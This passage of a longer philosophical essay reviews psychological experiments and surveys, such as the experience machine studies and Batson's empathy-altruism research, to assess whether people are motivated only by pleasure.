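In *Hedonism and the choice of everyday activities*, Taquet, Quoidbach and colleagues (2016) used a smartphone app to ask people at random moments how they felt, from 0 to 100, and which of 25 activities they were doing. They analysed answers from 28,212 people who had filled in at least two questionnaires within twelve hours.

The researchers reasoned that if people improved their mood whenever they had the chance, their present mood would not predict what they did next. But people in a bad mood were more likely to move on to something that usually improves mood, such as sport, a walk in nature or a chat. People in a good mood were more likely to move on to things that usually lower it, such as housework, work or waiting in a queue. On a Sunday, for example, an average person whose mood score was 10 in the morning had a 4.3 percent chance of being out in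 nature that afternoon, compared with 2.1 percent for someone who scored 90. Their chances of cleaning were 4.4 percent and 5.6 percent. Mood predicted sport, chatting and drinking better than either the time of day or the day of the week did.

This is evidence against the idea that people always do whatever will feel best in the next hour, but most hedonists do not believe that. They can say that a person in a good mood can tolerate an unpleasant hour, so she washes the dishes now to enjoy her evening more, but that when she feels bad she needs relief first.

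Taquet and colleagues prefer an idea they trace to Herbert Simon, that people have several goals at once and feelings help to decide which comes first. People in a bad mood give priority to feeling better, and a good mood frees them to work on other things, much as Carver and Scheier's translator puts less effort into the novel when it is going well. If so, the person washing the dishes may simply want a clean kitchen. The app recorded what people did but not why, so its data fit both explanations. Some of the activities that lowered mood, such as resting, were not sacrifices.

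The app data also cannot show that mood caused the choices, because tiredness, for example, might affect both. *Mood fluctuations shift cost–benefit tradeoffs in economic decisions* reports an experiment that changed people's moods with feedback unrelated to the choices they were about to make. People in a better mood were more willing to accept risk, delay or effort for a larger reward, and they decided faster. The researchers think a good mood signals that effort is likely to be rewarded. If the researchers are right, mood affects how hard people will work for a reward, but people might still want the reward only for the pleasure it brings.

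### Choosing anger and electric shocks

People sometimes choose to feel bad. In 2008, Maya Tamir and colleagues told participants that they would soon play either a violent computer game or one about serving customers in a restaurant. Participants rated how much they would like to do various things beforehand, such as listen to angry music or recall events that had made them angry. Those expecting the violent game were more interested in activities that would make them angry. Anger improved people's performance in the violent game but not in the restaurant game. In later experiments, Tamir and colleagues led people to believe that a particular emotion was useful, which made them want to feel it more.

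Tamir's results show that people treat feelings as tools, which is compatible with hedonism. A player may put up with a few minutes of anger because she expects to enjoy winning. The rival explanation is that she wants the win itself and uses anger to get it. The experimenters could separate these explanations by telling players that they will never find out how well they did. A player who wanted only the enjoyment of winning would then have little reason to make herself angry.

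Timothy Wilson and colleagues (2014) left people alone for 15 minutes with nothing to do but think or press a button that gave them an electric shock. They had all tried the shock beforehand and said they would pay to avoid another. Even so, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women shocked themselves at least once.

A hedonist would naturally say that boredom felt worse than a brief shock. When people said they would pay to avoid the shock, they were probably not comparing it with 15 minutes of boredom. But people gave themselves only a few shocks, apart from one man who pressed the button 190 times. Boredom soon returns, so someone seeking relief from it might have pressed more often. Perhaps people wanted to do something, or to see whether the shock was as bad as they remembered.

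Hsee and Bowen Ruan (2016) looked at uncertainty instead. They gave trick pens to people waiting for an experiment to start. Some people could tell which pens would give them a shock, and others could not. Those who could not tell clicked more pens, although all they gained from clicking one was learning whether it gave a shock.

A hedonist can say that not knowing is uncomfortable and that clicking a pen ends the discomfort. This reply has the same weakness as the hedonist's account of craving, because not knowing what a pen does is uncomfortable only for someone who wants to find out. In another of their experiments, people who first predicted how they would feel after seeing an unpleasant picture were less likely to choose to look at it. So expected feelings can influence such choices, but many people seem not to consider them until asked to predict them. This counts against the claim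 that people always act on a forecast of how they will feel, but not against the claim that a present feeling, such as curiosity, moves them.

### The experience machine and the joy pill

In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) described a device that could give people any experience they wanted. A user would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, while it seemed to her that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, in Nozick's 1989 version readers consider whether they would enter for the rest of their lives. They would forget having entered, and everyone else could use a machine too, so nobody would need to stay outside to look after others. Nozick expected most people to refuse because they want to do things, not just experience doing them.

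Nozick used the experience machine to attack a theory of well-being that says only how a life feels from the inside can make it good for the person living it. The example is also relevant to motives, because if people ultimately want only pleasure and relief, someone who fully believed the machine would work would seem to have every reason to get in.

In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky recalled the futurist Greg Stock telling him that pills would one day provide the joy of scientific discovery and be far more fun than real research. Yudkowsky answered that in that case he would make sure never to take them. The pill is a simpler case than the machine because it separates the joy from the discovery without necessarily taking him away from his friends or deceiving him about where he is.

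Yudkowsky thinks the joy has some value. He says he would see no value in a screensaver that made beautiful pictures nobody ever saw. He thinks a discovery has its full value only if someone really makes it and enjoys it. Like Butler, he denies that a welcome result of an action must be the reason for it. If he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing, it eases his pain, but he may have taken it mainly so that he could keep writing.

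This is one man's report of what he would do, and a hedonist might suspect that he enjoys thinking of himself as someone who refuses such pills. Researchers have since asked larger groups about similar cases.

### What the surveys found

Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's question in 2010. As The Chronicle of Higher Education reported, he asked students to imagine a visitor telling them that they had spent their whole lives in an experience machine and could now leave. He told some students nothing about their real lives, others that they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

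Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tested Nozick's original case and a new one about a stranger called Boris. Boris has unknowingly spent half of his life in a machine, including nearly all of his most enjoyable moments, and must now choose permanently between the machine and reality. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared a machine with an "experience pill", which changes how people feel but not what they perceive. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, asked American adults about a machine with and without the detail that all their friends and family had already entered machines of their own.

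| Survey | Situation | Chose reality, or refused the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers 2014 | Entering Nozick's machine | 84% |
| Hindriks and Douven 2018 | Entering a machine | 71% |
| Hindriks and Douven 2018 | Taking an experience pill | 47% |
| De Brigard 2010 | Leaving a machine, real life unknown | 54% |
| De Brigard 2010 | Leaving a machine for prison | 13% |
| De Brigard 2010 | Leaving a machine for a rich life in Monaco | 50% |
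| Weijers 2014 | Boris, happier in the machine | 45% |
| Rowland 2017 | Boris, equally happy either way | 90% |
| Weijers 2018 | Entering a machine | 58% |
| Weijers 2018 | Entering after all friends and family have | 32% |

De Brigard explains his results by status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, gives the example of researchers who rewarded students at random with either a mug or a chocolate bar. Only about 10 percent swapped when they had the chance. If people prefer whatever they already have, they will want to stay where they are, whether that is inside or outside the machine.

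The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the figure of 13 percent in support of this explanation, but that figure comes from students who were told that leaving the machine meant going to prison. Among those told nothing about their real lives, just over half wanted to leave. De Brigard had only about 24 students in each group. Basil Smith objected that leaving the machine would mean losing everyone they knew, so the students may have been attached to those people rather than to the status quo.

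Weijers's experiments suggest that status quo bias is only part of the explanation. Support for the machine was about 40 points higher in his Boris case than in Nozick's. He attributes about 16 of those points to removing distracting details, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to making the starting point neutral.

Rowland thinks that many people value both pleasure and reality, but value pleasure more. This would explain why many more of De Brigard's students chose reality when it meant living in Monaco than when it meant being in prison. People who value both resemble the mixed robot, which valued both water and reward.

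Some people also refuse because they do not accept the story, for instance because they worry that the machine will break down, although it works perfectly by stipulation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 34 percent of those who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's survey gave reasons of this kind, and that another 10 percent seemed to have imagined things not in the story. Someone who refuses because she expects a breakdown may be trying to protect her future pleasure. But even without both groups, about 37 of the remaining 50 students chose reality. Training in philosophy does not seem to help much. In Löhr's study *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, about 46 percent of the philosophers who chose reality misread the story in one of these ways, compared with 39 percent of other people.

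### What the answers show about motives

Most of this research is about well-being, and some of its questions are poor tests of what motivates people. Weijers and Rowland asked which choice would be best for Boris himself. A person could answer "reality" because she believes that a real life is better, yet be tempted by the machine if someone offered it to her. De Brigard asked students what they themselves would do, which is closer to a question about motives.

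Status quo bias also matters less for theories of motivation than for theories of well-being. If people refuse the machine because they prefer what is familiar, their refusal is poor evidence that reality is valuable. But that preference is not a desire for pleasure, unless they have it because change makes them uncomfortable.

Rowland's result is a bigger problem for motivational hedonism than those of the other surveys, provided that his participants would choose for themselves as they chose for Boris. A pure hedonist has no reason to prefer one of two lives that contain equal pleasure, so the answers should have split about evenly. Critics have complained that Rowland did not let people answer that the lives were equally good, but when he asked people to explain their choices, only one of the 73 who chose reality said that it made no difference. This preference for reality might be weak,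 since Boris would be equally happy either way, but motivational hedonism rules out even a weak ultimate desire for anything other than pleasure.

Answers to Weijers's question about friends and family suggest that much of what people value in reality is other people. When their friends and family had already gone, the share who chose reality fell from 58 to 32 percent. People seem to want their actual friends, and not only the pleasure of company, which a hedonist might cite to explain why they stay. The machine would have supplied that pleasure too, with improved versions of everyone they loved. The experience pill leaves those friends in place, which may be why more people accept it. Even so, 47 percent refused it, so many people share Yudkowsky's wish for more than the feeling.

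### Whether present unease explains the refusal

Hedonists also suggest that people refuse the machine because the thought of entering it feels bad now. Nozick told his readers to ignore any such distress, but people may not be able to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares those who refuse to people who avoid the dentist, or who would love to see another continent but are too afraid to fly.

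In a related argument from 2000, Matthew Silverstein held that pleasure shapes how all our desires form, including the desire to stay in touch with reality. But this view is closer to Garson's reinforcement hedonism than to motivational hedonism, since a desire that grew out of pleasure can still be a desire for real friends.

A hedonist can better explain her refusal by her unease, but unease is an odd reason to refuse. The machine would end it within minutes and make her forget it, so if she wanted only to stop feeling uneasy, she would do well to get in. A hedonist could reply that the moment of entering is too unpleasant for her to face, but then her refusal should resemble a fear of flying.

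A question from Benjamin and colleagues could help test this. They asked participants what they would choose, and asked some of them what they would want themselves to choose. Someone afraid of flying will often say that she wants herself to get on the plane. If most people who refuse the machine also want themselves to refuse it, their unease is not simply getting in the way of what they want.

The hedonist could answer that this further preference also comes from present unease. Even if it does, that does not make relief from unease the thing preferred. Yudkowsky says that he would stay out of a simulated world even if he could take a pill to forget that it was simulated. He would not be troubled by the thought of living in a simulation in either of the futures he is comparing. His present feelings may well produce his preference, as the pleasant thought of port helped to produce Moore's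 desire for it, but the preference is for a future in which his friends and discoveries are real.

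## Whether helping others is done for one's own feelings

People who want their friends to be real may also want those friends to do well, whether or not they ever hear about it. Philosophers call an ultimate desire for another person's well-being altruistic, and if anyone has such a desire, motivational hedonism is false.

Helping is hard to interpret because it usually benefits the helper too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* retell a story about the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who gave money to a beggar. When asked why, he said that the gift relieved both the beggar's distress and his own distress at seeing it. An observer could not have told which relief he wanted for its own sake.

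Altruism is the most studied test of hedonism partly because helping can require sacrifice, so a hedonist has to name a feeling that makes it worthwhile. The usual candidates are relief from the distress of seeing someone suffer, escape from guilt, and the warm glow of having done good. Experimenters can then give people another way to get the feeling and see whether they still help.

Most of this research is about egoism, the view that all ultimate desires are self-interested. Egoism is broader than hedonism because it allows that people may ultimately want to be rich or admired. Evidence against egoism is therefore also evidence against hedonism, but some explanations of helping that are compatible with egoism are not compatible with hedonism.

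### Offering people a way out

The psychologist Daniel Batson has run many of these experiments. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, explain his method with a story about two colleagues. Suzie is suddenly attentive to Frank, who could afford to take her to a concert, and he wonders whether she likes him or wants a ticket. When her father sends her two tickets, she invites John instead, which suggests that she was attentive to Frank because she wanted a ticket.

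Batson distinguishes two feelings that people have when they see someone in need. Personal distress includes feeling upset, alarmed or anxious. Empathy, in his sense, includes feeling sympathetic, compassionate or tender. Both can be unpleasant, but he thinks only empathy produces an ultimate desire to end the other person's suffering.

People who feel more empathy tend to help more. A hedonist can say that empathy is painful and that helping relieves the pain. But, as Sidgwick noted, someone who wants only to relieve their own pain can often turn away from the person in need instead.

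Batson and colleagues tested this in 1981 with 44 women, eleven in each of four groups. Each woman watched what she thought was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals while doing a task. Elaine was actually an actress on a recording, who looked clearly uncomfortable and said that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked each woman whether she would take Elaine's place.

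The researchers varied how much empathy the women felt by showing them a questionnaire, supposedly filled in by Elaine, with values and interests either very like or very unlike their own. They varied how easily the women could escape by telling some that if they refused, they could leave, and others that if they refused, they would have to watch eight more rounds of shocks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* sets out what each theory predicts.

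| Empathy | Escape | Helping if people want relief from distress | Helping if empathy is altruistic | Agreed to take the shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Easy | Low | Low | 18% |
| Low | Difficult | High | High | 64% |
| High | Easy | Low | High | 91% |
| High | Difficult | High | High | 82% |

The women who felt little empathy behaved as a hedonist would expect. Most helped if they would otherwise have to keep watching, and most left if they could. But ten of the eleven high-empathy women who were free to leave offered to take the shocks.

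These groups were very small, but Batson's team found the same pattern in further experiments with other people in need and other ways of escaping, with one exception. When the experimenters described the shocks as "clearly painful but not harmful", even people who felt a good deal of empathy helped less if they could leave. This is compatible with altruism, since someone may want to help Elaine but want even more to avoid pain. But it suggests that the altruistic desire, if it exists, is fairly easy to outweigh.

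A hedonist can also say that leaving the room doesn't always end the distress. Someone who walks out on her mother in serious trouble will keep thinking about her, and the high-empathy women may have expected to keep thinking about Elaine. Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this explanation in 2009 by varying how easily people expected to forget the person in need. Empathy was associated with helping even when people expected to forget fairly easily.

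### Guilt, praise and shared joy

A woman who leaves while Elaine is still receiving shocks may feel guilty afterward. The guilt explanation therefore predicts the observed result, that high-empathy people helped whether or not they could leave. Batson and colleagues tested this explanation by giving people excuses for not helping, in experiments that Batson and Shaw describe.

In one study, people decided whether to pledge time to a young woman in need. The pledge form showed that either five or two of the seven people asked before them had agreed. Refusing should feel less shameful when most others have refused, so people who were avoiding guilt should have helped less when only two had agreed. Only the people with low empathy helped less in that case.

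In another experiment, people could take electric shocks in someone else's place only if they first passed a test. The experimenters told some of them that most students failed it. Someone who only wanted a clear conscience could volunteer and then not try hard. Low-empathy participants did worse on the test when they thought it was difficult, whereas high-empathy participants did better. This is strong evidence against the guilt explanation, because people who were only avoiding guilt would have had no reason to try harder for the chance to be shocked.

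Fear of other people's disapproval does not explain the results either. Jim Fultz and colleagues had women read notes from Janet, a lonely student who hoped to find a friend, and gave them a chance to spend time with her. Among the women who believed that nobody would ever know if they refused, those who felt more empathy still offered her more time.

A person who helps in order to feel good about having helped should be disappointed if someone else helps first. Batson's team told people that they could save someone from electric shocks with no harm to themselves. Some then learned that they would not get the chance, and some learned that the other person would no longer be shocked. Among high-empathy participants, mood improved when the other person was safe, whether or not the participants had helped.

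This result is consistent with another hedonistic explanation, which Kyle Smith and colleagues proposed in 1989. They suggested that people who feel empathy help in order to share the other person's joy when things get better. If so, empathy should increase helping only when people expect to find out how things turned out for that person.

Their own results were unclear. Participants in the high-empathy group helped more whether or not they expected news. But a check suggested that the researchers had failed to manipulate empathy, so they regrouped participants by how much more empathy than distress they reported. In this second analysis, empathy made no difference to helping when participants expected no news. Batson and Shaw doubt that the regrouping was valid, but agree that the idea needed more testing.

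Batson's team then let people choose between hearing again from someone in need and hearing from someone else. The researchers told each participant that the chance of the person's situation improving by then was 20, 50 or 80 percent. People seeking shared joy should have chosen to hear from the person more often as that chance rose. High-empathy participants showed no such trend, though they chose to hear from the person more often than low-empathy participants did. A hedonist could reply that these participants were worried and wanted the worry to end, which even bad news might do. The experiment counts against the pursuit of joy more than against the pursuit of relief, and it measured interest in news, not helping.

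### Helping to cure one's own sadness

Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed the most influential rival explanation in 1987. They thought that empathy with a suffering person makes people sad, and that people help because they have learned that helping cheers them up. In their view, high-empathy people stay and help because leaving the laboratory would not end their sadness, while helping offers a way to feel better.

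To test whether people help in order to improve their own mood, Cialdini's team gave participants a placebo and described it as a drug. They told some of them that it would temporarily keep their mood from changing, so these people could not expect helping to cheer them up. Empathy no longer made them noticeably more helpful, as we would expect if people had been helping to feel better.

This directly tests both hedonism and Cialdini's theory. Someone who helps while believing that nothing can improve her mood comes close to Garson's decisive case, though she might still expect to feel better when the drug wears off.

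Batson and Shaw replied that Cialdini's procedure may have distracted people from the person in need. If the news about the drug made participants think about themselves, they might have helped less because they had stopped feeling empathy. David Schroeder and colleagues tested the sadness explanation and found no support for it.

Batson and Shaw recommended telling people that something enjoyable would soon lift their mood whether or not they helped. If people help only to relieve their sadness, this should remove their reason to help. Mark Schaller and Cialdini tested this in 1988 and claimed support for their theory, though they admitted that the evidence was weak. The amount of help people offered differed in the direction their theory predicted, but the difference was statistically significant only in an uncorrected analysis that took account of the time of semester. The proportion of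 people who helped was at least as consistent with altruism as with their theory.

In two similar studies in 1989, Batson's team gave participants the chance to take shocks for another student, or to give time to a young woman who was supporting her brother and sister after their parents had died. Empathy increased helping even when people expected to feel better without helping, so sadness is unlikely to explain most of the effect. Batson and Shaw also thought the sadness explanation was probably wrong, though they added that they might be mistaken.

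### Feeling at one with the other person

Cialdini later offered a different explanation with Brown and other colleagues. In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), they argued that people who feel close to someone see part of themselves in that person. If so, helping a friend may not be selfless.

In their first study, 90 students imagined that someone they barely knew, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative had just been evicted. They said how much help they would give, from nothing to an apartment guide to a place to stay. To measure "oneness", the researchers asked students which pair of circles, overlapping to different degrees, represented the relationship, and how much they would use the word "we" for themselves and the other person.

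Students who felt more empathy offered more help, but this link disappeared when the researchers took oneness into account. The researchers found the same in two further studies and concluded that empathy is mainly a sign of oneness, which is the actual cause of the helping. Batson and colleagues objected to their methods and ran two experiments designed to avoid the problems, in which empathy clearly increased helping.

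The circles also probably did not measure a merged self. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Sophia, who saves money at 30 to be comfortable at 70. Her saving is self-interested because she will be that 70-year-old. Someone who draws two overlapping circles for herself and her brother does not think she *is* her brother. Cialdini's team accepted that people do not confuse their bodies with other people's, and said that only their conceptions of themselves overlap.

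Even if Cialdini is right about oneness, this does little to support hedonism. Suppose a woman wants her brother to have somewhere to live because she sees herself in him. Her desire may not be altruistic, but it isn't a desire for a pleasant feeling of her own. A hedonist would have to add that she wants him housed only because his trouble makes her feel bad, and Batson's other experiments test explanations of that kind.

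### Larger studies and younger helpers

Most of Batson's experiments used few participants, and many well-known findings in psychology have failed to replicate with larger samples. William McAuliffe and colleagues ran a preregistered online study with 680 people in 2018, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that it clearly supported the link between empathy and helping. Hedonists also accept that people who feel empathy help more, so this result does not count against them.

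To produce empathy, many experimenters ask one group to imagine how a person feels and another to stay objective, assuming that imagining raises empathy. In the same study, McAuliffe and colleagues found that imagining may do little, and that the instruction to stay objective lowers empathy instead. Their 2020 meta-analysis, *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*, reached a similar conclusion. The groups still differ in empathy, so experimenters can still compare them. But the instruction to stay objective might also discourage people from getting involved, which would reduce helping for a reason other than lower empathy. The experiment with Elaine avoids this problem because it used similarity, not these instructions, to vary empathy.

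Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that even toddlers of about 18 months will help an adult by crossing a room to pick up a dropped clothes peg, even if they have to stop playing with a new toy. They do this without being rewarded, and in one study rewards made children less inclined to help later. They are probably too young to be managing their reputations, but adults may have praised them for helping before.

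A desire to help that began with praise can still be an ultimate desire, so its origin in praise matters less for hedonism than it may seem. Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz call such desires "non-classical" altruism.

### Which explanations survive

Stich, Doris and Preston-Roedder (2010) concluded in their review, *Altruism*, that the research had not settled the question but had made "illuminating progress". They were less impressed by evolutionary arguments on either side, such as Sober and Wilson's argument about parental care. Stich and Doris reached a similar verdict with two other colleagues in the 2025 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. They think the experiments count strongly against the view that people who feel empathy help only to escape an unpleasant sight, and make fear of social disapproval a much less plausible explanation for their helping.

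They also point out that Batson never tested whether people help because they fear punishment from God. Many people believe that God knows what they do and may punish them for refusing to help, so sealed envelopes and anonymous forms would not remove this fear. If they also think that God is stricter when they feel empathy, fear of punishment predicts the same results as altruism. A hedonist can use this explanation, since punishment is unpleasant, but it does not apply to helpers who expect no such punishment.

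The other alternatives in the entry are problems for altruism but do not support hedonism. People may help because they ultimately want to be fair or to follow the norms of their culture, and neither desire is for another person's good or for pleasure. Some helping may also be a habit or an inherited response with no ultimate desire behind it, in which case it would support neither view.

Cialdini and colleagues made the more general criticism that Batson's team ruled out selfish motives one at a time, each in a different experiment, when different motives may operate in different situations. Perhaps guilt moved the women who could have left Elaine, and the hope of a warm glow moved those who had a good excuse to refuse. This is possible, but a hedonist who relies on it has to suppose that whenever an experiment removes one selfish reason to help, another is strong enough to take its place,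 and hedonism then loses much of the simplicity that made it attractive.

A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thought that the 2010 chapter by Stich and his colleagues was too kind to egoists. He argued that people appear to have many kinds of motive, that every test so far has been consistent with this, and that egoists have to rely on untested versions of their theory. He concluded that egoism is probably false, or at least that there is no rational basis for believing it. His conclusion seems right about the kind of hedonism in which people help others because they expect to feel relief or pleasure.

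The experiments are much weaker evidence against a hedonist who appeals to present feelings. A woman may feel worse now at the thought of leaving Elaine to her shocks than at the thought of taking her place, even if she expects to forget Elaine within an hour. This view predicts as much helping as altruism does in every group. To answer it, we need an argument about what the woman's displeasure represents, such as Carruthers's claim that it represents Elaine's suffering as bad.

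### Why helpers feel good

Helping often feels good. In *Does Spending Money on Others Promote Happiness?*, Lara Aknin and colleagues (2020) had 712 students buy something either for themselves or for a stranger in need. Those who bought for a stranger were happier afterwards. In two larger experiments, people instead remembered spending money on themselves or on someone else. Remembering generosity had no benefit in the first experiment and a small one in the second.

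Batson and Shaw point out that the pleasure people get from helping does not show that they help in order to get it. A woman who wants her friend to recover will be pleased when he does, much as Butler's hungry man enjoys food because he already wanted it.

A woman who wanted only to share in her friend's happiness would be just as pleased by his recovery as one who wanted him to recover for his own sake. To learn which a woman wanted, we would have to see whether she helps him even when she will never hear how he is, or when she can feel better without helping him.
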